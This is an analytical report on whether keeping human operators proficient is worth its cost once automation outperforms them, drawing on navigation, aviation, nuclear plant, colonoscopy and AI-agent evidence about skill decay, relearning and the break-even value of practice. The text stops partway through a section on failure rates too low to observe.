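# Whether keeping people proficient is worth the cost once automation outperforms them

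## The question, its terms and how it arose

When a machine can do a job better than people, whoever runs the work has to decide whether to keep paying for people who can still do it. This choice arises wherever automation has taken over skilled work that safety depends on, such as flying aircraft or running chemical plants. It now also arises with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some people think workers must stay in practice because every machine eventually fails. Others would rather spend the money on systems that never need a person to step in.

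Navigation at sea is a clear example. *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, reports that 95 per cent of GPS position errors measured in early 2011 were 2.2 metres or less. The manual chapter *Navigational Errors* says that an experienced observer using a sextant, a hand-held instrument that measures the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, is seldom off by more than 2 miles in favourable conditions. Two miles is over a thousand times the GPS figure. Yet the US Navy pays officers to learn the sextant. Its course for ship navigators, which covers both electronic systems and the older methods, grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The commander of the surface forces also requires every ship crossing open ocean to practise celestial navigation on the way.

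The Navy had earlier decided the other way, ending all celestial training in the fleet in 2006. It brought the training back for ship navigators in 2011 because the threat of cyberattacks was growing, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. An officer who taught navigation at the Naval Academy told the newspaper, "The problem is, there's no backup." Civilian authorities have since come to a similar view. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised shipowners, ports and yacht owners to plan for the loss of satellite navigation, because jamming (which blocks the signal) and spoofing (which supplies a false position) had become much more common in the Black Sea, the Baltic and elsewhere. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports the agency's reasoning that many of the alternative technologies are unlikely to be available at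 scale soon, so mariners have to keep up navigation practices that still work during an outage.

In this report, a *takeover* happens when a person assumes a task that automation was performing, whether the system requests it or the person decides to step in. *Proficiency* is the ability to do a task to a stated standard, unaided and without retraining. An officer who passed a sextant course ten years ago but would need a week's revision is not proficient in this sense, even with a certificate. A *skill reserve* is human proficiency that an organisation keeps, beyond what daily work needs, for times when the automation is unavailable or wrong. Wrong automation can be harder to notice, because a spoofed receiver shows a false position that looks good, whereas a jammed one shows no position and the crew knows at once that it must find another way.

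### Bainbridge's argument

Most later discussion goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote it in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, the finding that operators' errors had helped cause the accident prompted managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge's paper explained why partial removal could make matters worse.

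She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In a plant that mostly runs itself, those tasks are watching the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. The manual skill that deteriorates most is the sense of how strongly to act and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice and struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction a minute earlier. Knowledge of the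 process fades because people retrieve best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment, and those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and something is probably already wrong with the process, so an operator whose skills have faded has to do a job that demands more skill than usual.

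Monitoring is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, if the computer has the job because it handles more variables more quickly than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

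These steps lead to her best-known conclusion, that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Operators in a plant with frequent alarms practise controlling the process as part of their daily work. If a plant almost never needs them to step in, they get no such practice, and the employer has to provide all of it separately, through simulators or periods of manual control.

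The "may" matters, and Bainbridge's whole argument applies only if an organisation expects the operator to take over. The operator then has to get practice somehow. She did not think a person should always be the backup. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

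Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, not from an experiment of her own. Some direct evidence did exist. Strauch describes work by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to office software, citing studies that link sustained use of AI to reduced vigilance and to *deskilling*, the loss of a person's existing skill because automation has replaced the practice that maintained it. It also considers newcomers who never acquire the skill. Bainbridge had mentioned this group only in passing, when she worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

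### Capability and reliability

Whether a skill reserve is worth anything depends on how the automation fails, which is hard to judge from its average performance. *Capability* is how well automation performs when it works, and *reliability* is how often it works as intended. Jamming in the Baltic makes GPS less reliable there but doesn't change its capability, which is accuracy to within a couple of metres.

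Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured accuracy and reliability separately for 15 AI models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were either general assistant work on the web and with files or simulated airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random, and asked the models how confident they were in their answers. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to such disturbances and the quality of the confidence estimates, rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base, but the consistency measure shows why accuracy leaves so much out.

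If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the researchers average it over all tasks. Two agents can both succeed 60 per cent of the time and have very different scores. If one always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, *p* is either 1 or 0 and its score is 1. If the other has a 60 per cent chance on every task, its score is (0.2)², or 0.04. An employer can give the first agent's 40 bad tasks to people and let the skill for the remaining 60 lapse. With the second agent, people might have to step in on any task, and nobody knows beforehand which.

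One objection is that the distinction will vanish as machines improve, because a system that never errs is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that two equally accurate systems that still make errors can fail in entirely different patterns.

The same gap between averages and particular cases lets a machine beat people overall and still lose to them on a few cases. Suppose a job consists of 10,000 ordinary cases and 10 unusual ones, with failures as in this invented example:

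| Cases | Machine alone | Person alone | Machine, with a person taking the 10 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 10 failures | 100 failures | 10 failures |
| 10 unusual | 8 failures | 3 failures | 3 failures |
| All 10,010 | 18 failures | 103 failures | 13 failures |

Although the machine is more than five times as reliable as the person overall, the best arrangement still gives the person ten cases. This avoids five failures only if the person takes over in the right ten. When the person takes over an ordinary case by mistake, its chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so about 560 mistaken takeovers, under 6 per cent of the ordinary cases, cancel the whole benefit. If lack of practice makes the person fail on seven of the unusual cases instead of three, the person prevents only one failure, and about 110 mistaken takeovers cancel that. The example also counts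 every failure as equally bad. If the unusual cases are the ones that kill people, preventing a few failures can matter much more.

Washington's Metro was a real example of the pattern when it returned its Red Line to automatic driving in December 2024. In the following months, no automatic train on that line ran a red signal, while trains on the manually driven lines ran three, according to WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a report to the transit authority's board. The end-to-end trip fell from 70 minutes to 66. However, in the first month the automatic trains on one line overshot their platform stopping points 84 times, compared with 24 times for manually driven trains across the whole system. The automatic trains still stopped correctly 99.97 per cent of the time.

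By early April the Red Line's overshoots had dropped sharply. More than a fifth of them had occurred at a single station, where investigators found that one series of railcars was falsely detecting a trackside marker. Fixing that fault takes engineering, not driving practice. As automatic operation spread to other lines, though, the number of overshoots rose again. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025) counted 538 between January and late October 2025, when trains ran mostly in automatic mode, against 111 in the same months of 2024, when drivers mostly had the controls. Automatic trains were plainly worse than drivers at stopping in the right place, but they may well have been safer throughout, because an overshoot is usually a nuisance (the train skips the platform) and a missed red signal can be a disaster.

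### Five premises, and where opponents attack them

The case for keeping skill rests on five premises.

1. Automation will sometimes fail in ways that it cannot handle.
2. A person can notice the failure and act in time.
3. A practised person does this better than an unpractised one.
4. No engineered fallback, meaning a backup built into the system that works without a person, does as well for less.
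5. The gain exceeds the cost of practice plus the harm of unneeded interventions, which are takeovers when the automation was right.

The Navy's sextant training fits these premises fairly well. Hostile states can jam GPS, and a navigator in mid-ocean has hours to respond. Practice adds little danger, because the crew can take star sights while the ship continues to steer by satellite. The second premise is the weakest here, since a spoofed position gives no warning. The course supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, told the U.S. Department of War that people who start with the older methods learn to look at the electronic chart and think "that doesn't look right". This is an instructor's testimony about his own course, not a measurement, but it identifies a second use for a skill reserve, since the knowledge that lets a navigator replace the machine may also help the navigator notice its errors.

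The case fails if any one of its five premises is false. In practice, the dispute is over the second, fourth and fifth. Much of the evidence against premise 2 comes from Bainbridge herself, who says that people can stay vigilant for only half an hour and that some failures are over within seconds. If nobody can notice or respond in time, practice doesn't help, however skilled the person is.

The opponent challenges premise 4 by pointing to machines that back up other machines. A plant that can shut itself down into a state where it can remain without immediate danger may not need a person to rescue it. Navigation is moving in this direction too. *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) reports that a US Navy aviation centre has shown that an uncrewed aircraft can fly its mission and land aboard a ship without GPS or a pilot. If such equipment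 becomes cheap and common on ships, the argument from "no backup" weakens, though the equipment would still have to withstand whatever had disabled the GPS.

Premise 5 becomes harder to defend as machines improve. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which examines how employers invest in skill while AI gets better, notes that keeping a weaker worker engaged lowers output even as it builds the worker's skill. It also cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially where the AI was the stronger partner. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. In its model, people treat the AI's advice and their own judgement as independent evidence when both partly rest on the same information, so they count that information twice. Past a certain level of AI capability,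 the AI alone then outperforms the person working with it. In the same model, people who combined the evidence ideally would always add something.

Both works concern decisions in which the machine is running and a person can overrule it. They are evidence against keeping people proficient in case the automation is *wrong*. They are much less informative about keeping people proficient in case it is *unavailable*, because a navigator without a satellite signal has no better machine to interfere with.

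Both sides can accept Premise 1 for most purposes, since a designer who builds in an automatic shutdown already expects failures. They can also accept Premise 3, that skills fade without use, and disagree only about how to respond. One side would pay for practice, while the other would stop counting on people in an emergency.

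## How fast unused skills fade

Few people dispute the third premise, that a practised person copes with a failure better than an unpractised one. But some parts of a skill fade much sooner than others, and some come back quickly, so an employer deciding how much practice to pay for also needs to know which parts these are.

A person who takes over from automation might also do badly for several reasons. They may have lost the skill through disuse, which is called deskilling. A younger worker may never have learned it, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call never-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. Or the person may still have the skill but not know what the machine was doing when it failed. Refresher practice helps with a faded skill but not with this last problem, as when a pilot doesn't know where the aircraft is. Few studies separate these problems clearly.

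### When practice stops

In the simplest experiments, researchers train people, keep them away from the task for a while and then test them again. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 such results from 53 articles and expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) re-examined the review and reported that people lost almost nothing in the first day and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss of that size would take someone from the middle of a newly trained group to roughly the 8th percentile. But the evidence for long gaps was thin. About half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 per cent came from gaps of more than a year.

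The review also mixed very different tasks. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, the loss of accuracy within the first week shrank from about 1 standard deviation to 0.13. Some of the original tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, probably fade much faster than anything a person does at work.

The newest large meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, again on skills that involve movement, including medical procedures and military tasks. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about thirteen months. Tatel's dissertation, which draws on nearly the same data, gives the predicted losses after specific periods without use. The last column below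 converts the loss of accuracy into a rank, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Months without use | Loss of accuracy (standard deviations) | Loss of speed (standard deviations) | New accuracy rank of a person who started at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 32nd percentile |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 24th percentile |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 12th percentile |

An employer couldn't set a training schedule from this table alone, because the length of the gap accounted for only about 14 per cent of the real variation in accuracy losses between results. Two skills left unused for the same six months can lose very different amounts of accuracy. People kept real-world tasks better than laboratory ones and complex tasks better than simple ones, though Tatel could not separate these effects because the real-world tasks were also more complex. Even occasional chances to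 perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy.

The table also leaves out purely mental skills, which someone taking over from automation needs at least as much. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study that covered both kinds of skill. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

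The 1998 review also found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, likewise linked heavier cognitive demands to greater loss, although it found only modest losses on complex tasks overall. These two results don't necessarily conflict, because a complex task may not depend mainly on memory and diagnosis.

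### Pilots who fly with automation

Airline pilots still watch the instruments while the autopilot flies, and many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then. Experiments in which people stop using a skill completely may therefore overstate how much automation erodes pilots' skills.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with automated navigation. They followed a programmed route on autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and then by hand without the display. Only two said they ever practised hand-flying without the display, but the group did it fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet without the display, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference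 was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and the climb after an abandoned landing, using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All of them had trained with beacons but no longer practised with them. They remembered how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers scored.

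The researchers then secretly disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When one altimeter failed, five pilots never checked it against the others. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the pilots who checked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

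The pilots mostly kept their handling skills, but their ability to navigate and diagnose looked weak. This differs somewhat from Bainbridge's expectation that an expert who only monitors would end up handling the plant like a novice. The weakness in diagnosis is a problem for anyone relying on people to take over, because an automation failure tends to call for diagnosis first.

But the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that any individual had got worse. They also asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. A correlation among 16 people, though, cannot rule out that the weaker navigators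 were already more easily distracted.

The seven pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the three faults, which casts some doubt on the third premise. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't carry over to others. With a group this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is a reason to doubt that hours of practice alone prepare someone for an unfamiliar fault.

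Manual flying skill seems to depend on recent practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand, without a display showing them how to steer, and measured how far they drifted from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who made only two or three landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to routes, so other differences between the fleets may have contributed, but experience alone evidently didn't preserve the long-haul pilots' accuracy.

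*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues that found a similar link between recent flying and manual handling. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence when they flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The studies measured performance differently, which may be why these results sound worse than Casner's "mostly intact" hand skills. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as missing an altitude by 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from a path. A pilot can be noticeably rusty and still make few large errors.

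### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can analyse the camera image during the examination and mark possible growths for the doctor. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' unaided detection changed after four Polish centres introduced such software. They measured how often a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

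The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations beforehand (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

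The software may not have caused the fall. The researchers observed the centres and didn't assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so anything else that changed in the same months, such as workload, could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Only 648 of the later examinations took place without AI. If those patients differed from the patients examined with AI, detection could have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

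*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) brings together several such points from critics. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because advanced growths are less common and a study of this size could miss a change in them. The fall also remained after the researchers statistically adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, although such an adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

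Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were experienced and kept performing colonoscopies, yet the fall appeared within three months. In the experiments on disuse, people who stopped altogether took about twice as long to lose half the accuracy they had gained from training. Doctors used to having the software mark growths may have searched less carefully without it. Gan and Gan also note that the study cannot separate lost skill from a change in effort. The difference matters because a doctor who has stopped concentrating might recover within a few examinations, while one who no longer recognises a flat growth would need training.

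A randomised trial could settle much of this by having some doctors work with AI and others without it for several months, then testing both groups unaided on similar patients. The search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study other than the Polish one with direct evidence that unaided performance declines. A prospective trial by another group has since examined the question by tracking how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill over time as scarce. The Polish result is a good reason to run more trials, but it is not enough on its own to establish how fast AI erodes expertise.

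### Skills that people never learn

The experienced Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas without AI. The concern with beginners who train with AI is that they may never develop this skill. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI detection did better in their later independent examinations. With only six doctors, differences in talent could explain the result, but software that points out growths might also teach beginners what they look like.

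Experiments outside medicine suggest that an AI tool's effect on learning depends on how the learner uses it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On average, those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards, but those who used it for explanations learned more than those who mostly let it write the code. Gan and Gan rightly treat this as evidence about how skill forms, since the study didn't measure long-term loss in people who were already skilled.

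Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among high-school students practising mathematics. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Practising with a tool therefore doesn't necessarily build the underlying skill, and a student's scores while using the tool may not reveal the problem.

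Calculators are the best-known case in which people feared a loss of skill that did not occur. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is weak evidence about any particular skill, and it may arise because people already in cognitive decline stop using technology. The calculator studies are more relevant, but they took place in classrooms, where teachers can require students to learn the method too. Employees who use AI assistants to meet deadlines may have no such requirement.

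The evidence on navigation aids is less reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a study that linked habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They suggest that generative AI might do more harm than the calculator because a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a chatbot can also do the reasoning. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence does not yet support a stronger claim.

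### Relearning

A person who has lost a skill can usually regain it much more easily than a beginner can learn it. Tatel recounts some of the earliest evidence, which comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for a little more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Hill and colleagues learned to type over five months in a study published in 1913, and one of them tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. In these studies, people started below their old level but regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it.

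Relearning during a test can hide how much someone has forgotten. If a test allows ten attempts and the researcher reports only the average, nine better attempts can mask a poor first one. Tatel found 122 results in which people apparently improved after more than a week without practice, and thinks that relearning during the test explains some of them. If so, the meta-analyses understate how badly people do on their first attempt, which may be the only one that matters when someone is restarting a heart.

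A more recent experiment suggests that people may need only a little practice to recover a faded skill, if there is time for it. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours on a simulated oil-rig rescue. The students returned after an average of 73 days, and each performed the task both alone and in a team of three. Teams lost less skill when their members first did the whole task alone than when they went straight into the team exercise. Practising as a team first did not help individuals in the same way. The students were beginners at a computer game, so the exact amounts won't transfer to a control room, but a brief individual warm-up is cheap enough for an employer to try.

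Fast relearning weakens the case for constant practice wherever a failure leaves time to recover. A navigator in mid-ocean who loses GPS can take a few bad star sights, find the mistakes and be competent again before the ship nears land. In such cases, an employer might keep the manuals, the equipment and an occasional refresher, and accept that people will be rusty at first. This works only if they once learned the skill properly. A generation of navigators who never used a sextant would have to learn from the beginning. Fast relearning also doesn't help a pilot whose airspeed readings have just failed, because the stall warning may sound long before any old skill returns.

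## When keeping people ready to take over pays for itself

Practice can preserve a skill, but it costs money, and people who are ready to take over will sometimes do so when the automation is right. Under the fifth premise, the losses that practised people prevent must outweigh both the cost of practice and the harm from these mistaken takeovers. Whether they do depends most on how often the automation fails.

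### Choosing a person or a machine to catch failures

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It resembles signal detection theory, which analyses how well an observer separates real signals from noise. To apply the criterion, a designer needs the probability that a failure is present and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. The designer also needs to know how likely the person and the machine each are to miss a failure or give a false alarm (a response when nothing is wrong).

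Suppose *p* is the probability of a failure on any one occasion, *M* is the extra cost of missing a failure instead of catching it, and *F* is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing. The expected cost of relying on either the person or the machine is then

*p* × (chance of a miss) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (chance of a false alarm) × *F*

and the better choice is whichever has the lower total.

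Suppose a person misses 5 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal occasions, while a machine misses 20 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of normal occasions. If a failure is present on one occasion in 1,000, the person is the better choice only when a miss costs at least 100 times as much as a false alarm. If a failure is present on one occasion in 100,000, a miss has to cost at least 10,000 times as much. The person's error rates are the same in both cases, but when failures are rarer, the person raises many more false alarms for each failure caught.

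People could avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they would miss more failures. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same trade-off in automated alarms, where a designer who wants few misses has to accept many false alarms if real hazards are rare.

Whether the person or the computer should decide can also change during a task. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his analysis of an engine failure during takeoff. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below a certain decision speed and continue otherwise, and they have only a second or two to recognise the alert, decide and act. Inagaki compared the expected losses, allowing for false alerts, pilots who hesitate and costs that vary with the situation. Well below the decision speed, the pilot should decide. Just below it, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide.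 The value of a skill reserve can therefore fall to almost nothing within a few seconds.

### The yearly value of a skill reserve

An employer deciding whether to fund practice has to compare a practised person with an unpractised one. The ingredients are much the same, added up over a year:

yearly value = *N* × *g* × *L* − *C* − *H*

Here *N* is the number of failures that need a takeover, *g* is the increase in the takeover success rate from practice, and *L* is the loss that a successful takeover avoids. *C* is the cost of practice, and *H* is the harm from unnecessary interventions.

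The gain *g* depends on diagnosis as well as handling skill. Curry and Gai (1976), as described in a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. If practice raises the chance of a proper correction from 80 to 99 per cent, *g* is 19 percentage points when pilots always identify the fault, but less than 10 when they identify it only half the time. Casner's airline pilots nearly always noticed a fault but often failed to work out what to do, which suggests that identification can limit the gain.

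Now imagine a country whose airlines make 1 million flights a year. Ten times a year, the automation fails and the pilots have to take over. Unpractised pilots save the aircraft 80 per cent of the time and practised pilots 95 per cent, and each lost aircraft costs $1 billion. Practice costs $200 million a year, and unneeded interventions cost another $200 million. All these numbers are hypothetical.

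Practice then saves 1.5 aircraft a year, worth $1.5 billion, at a total cost of $400 million. If engineers improve the automation until it fails only once in ten years, the same practice saves only $15 million a year. Practice saves an average of $150 million per failure (15 per cent of $1 billion), so it breaks even at about 2.7 failures a year ($400 million divided by $150 million).

| Case | Failures a year that need a takeover | Losses practice prevents | Cost of practice and unneeded interventions | Net value |
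|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original automation | 10 | $1.5 billion | $400 million | +$1.1 billion |
| Break-even | about 2.7 | $400 million | $400 million | 0 |
| Better automation | 0.1 | $15 million | $400 million | −$385 million |
| Original automation with an engineered fallback | 0.1 | $15 million | $400 million | −$385 million |

In the last row, the automation still fails 10 times a year, but an independent engineered fallback handles 99 per cent of the failures. Pilots face only the remaining 0.1 failures a year, so the value of their practice drops as much as it would if the automation itself failed that rarely. Practice stops paying for itself once the fallback handles about 73 per cent of failures.

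With practised pilots and no fallback, the airlines lose half an aircraft a year on average and pay the $400 million, for a total of $900 million. With the fallback and unpractised pilots, they lose an average of $20 million a year in aircraft. Buying the fallback instead of keeping pilots practised therefore saves money if the fallback costs less than $880 million a year. This assumes that the fallback causes no accidents of its own, that whatever disables the automation doesn't also disable the fallback, and that the failures the fallback can't handle are no harder for pilots than the others. The last assumption may be wrong, because a fault that neither machine could handle may well be too hard for the pilot too.

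The example assumes that pilots are on board anyway. At 10 failures a year, even unpractised pilots save eight aircraft, which is worth $8,000 per flight. At 0.1 failures a year, having them on board is worth $80 per flight, probably less than their wages. An airline that stops paying for practice may therefore soon question whether to keep employing pilots.

### When the person does the damage

The $200 million for unneeded interventions is equivalent to losing one aircraft every five years. At 10 failures a year, practised pilots save 7.5 extra aircraft in that time, so the loss is easy to accept. But at 0.1 failures a year, practice saves only one aircraft about every 67 years. Even if practice were free, the country would lose many more aircraft to mistaken takeovers than it saved, so even someone who refuses to put a price on life would have a reason to object to keeping pilots ready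 to take over.

The calculation should count against practice only the harm it adds, because unpractised pilots with the same authority will also sometimes take over by mistake. Practice might make pilots more confident and so more likely to interfere, or better at recognising when to leave the automation alone. If practice makes no difference to these mistakes, *H* is zero and the break-even point drops to about 1.3 failures a year.

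Real accidents don't show which error is more common. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) repeats the researcher Asaf Degani's observation that switching off automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster, and so has leaving it on. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators cut back emergency cooling water that an automatic system had correctly started.

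In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received advice to manoeuvre left or right. They rejected 43.4 per cent of the wrong advice and 24.7 per cent of the right advice, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. If such an aid were wrong once in 1,000 times, people who behaved this way would reject right advice about 570 times for each time they rejected wrong advice. Users of an aid that reliable would presumably learn to trust it more, which would lower the ratio, but they might then also miss more of its errors.

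Better automation may also raise the cost of practice. In the mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people build the relevant skill only on cases where the AI fails, so as failures become rarer, people must work on a larger share of all cases to keep their skill constant. If so, *C* rises while *N* falls, and both changes reduce the value of the skill reserve.

### A regulator's estimate

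Regulators sometimes have to do this calculation with real accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) is a US rule that makes airline pilots practise for rare emergencies such as stalls and false airspeed readings. To estimate the benefits, the FAA looked for accidents between 1988 and 2009 in which investigators had found fault with training, and identified 11 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. It then scored how much the training would have helped in each, and priced the deaths by what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost up to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*.

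Several airlines objected that accident rates had fallen dramatically, so older accidents exaggerated future risk. They wanted the FAA to count only the most recent ten years. The FAA kept the full 22 years, arguing that the causes of the older accidents were still relevant. When it also tried the ten-year period, the estimated benefits rose by about 17 per cent.

That result is less strange than it looks, because a few accidents can dominate such an estimate. If accidents happen at random, 11 in 22 years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.5 to 20 for the long-run average over that length of time. Scaling the FAA's benefits to match gives roughly $340 million to $1.2 billion, and the lower end is slightly below the highest cost estimate. The true uncertainty is wider, because death tolls vary greatly between accidents and the effectiveness scores are judgements. The rule was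 probably worth its cost, but the accident record alone isn't enough to prove it.

The FAA also describes a crash that practice seems to have helped cause. In November 2001, the co-pilot of American Airlines flight 587 moved the rudder so excessively in response to turbulence from another aircraft that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. Investigators found that a simulator exercise at the airline could have given him an exaggerated idea of what such turbulence does. His case illustrates how rehearsing a rare emergency can lead people to react as if they were in one when they are not, although he was not taking over from failed automation.

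### Failure rates too low to observe

The FAA had accidents to count, but a new system may fail so rarely that nobody has seen it fail. Testers then have to show that the failure rate is below some limit. To be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in *n* trials, they need about 3*n* trials in a row without a failure.

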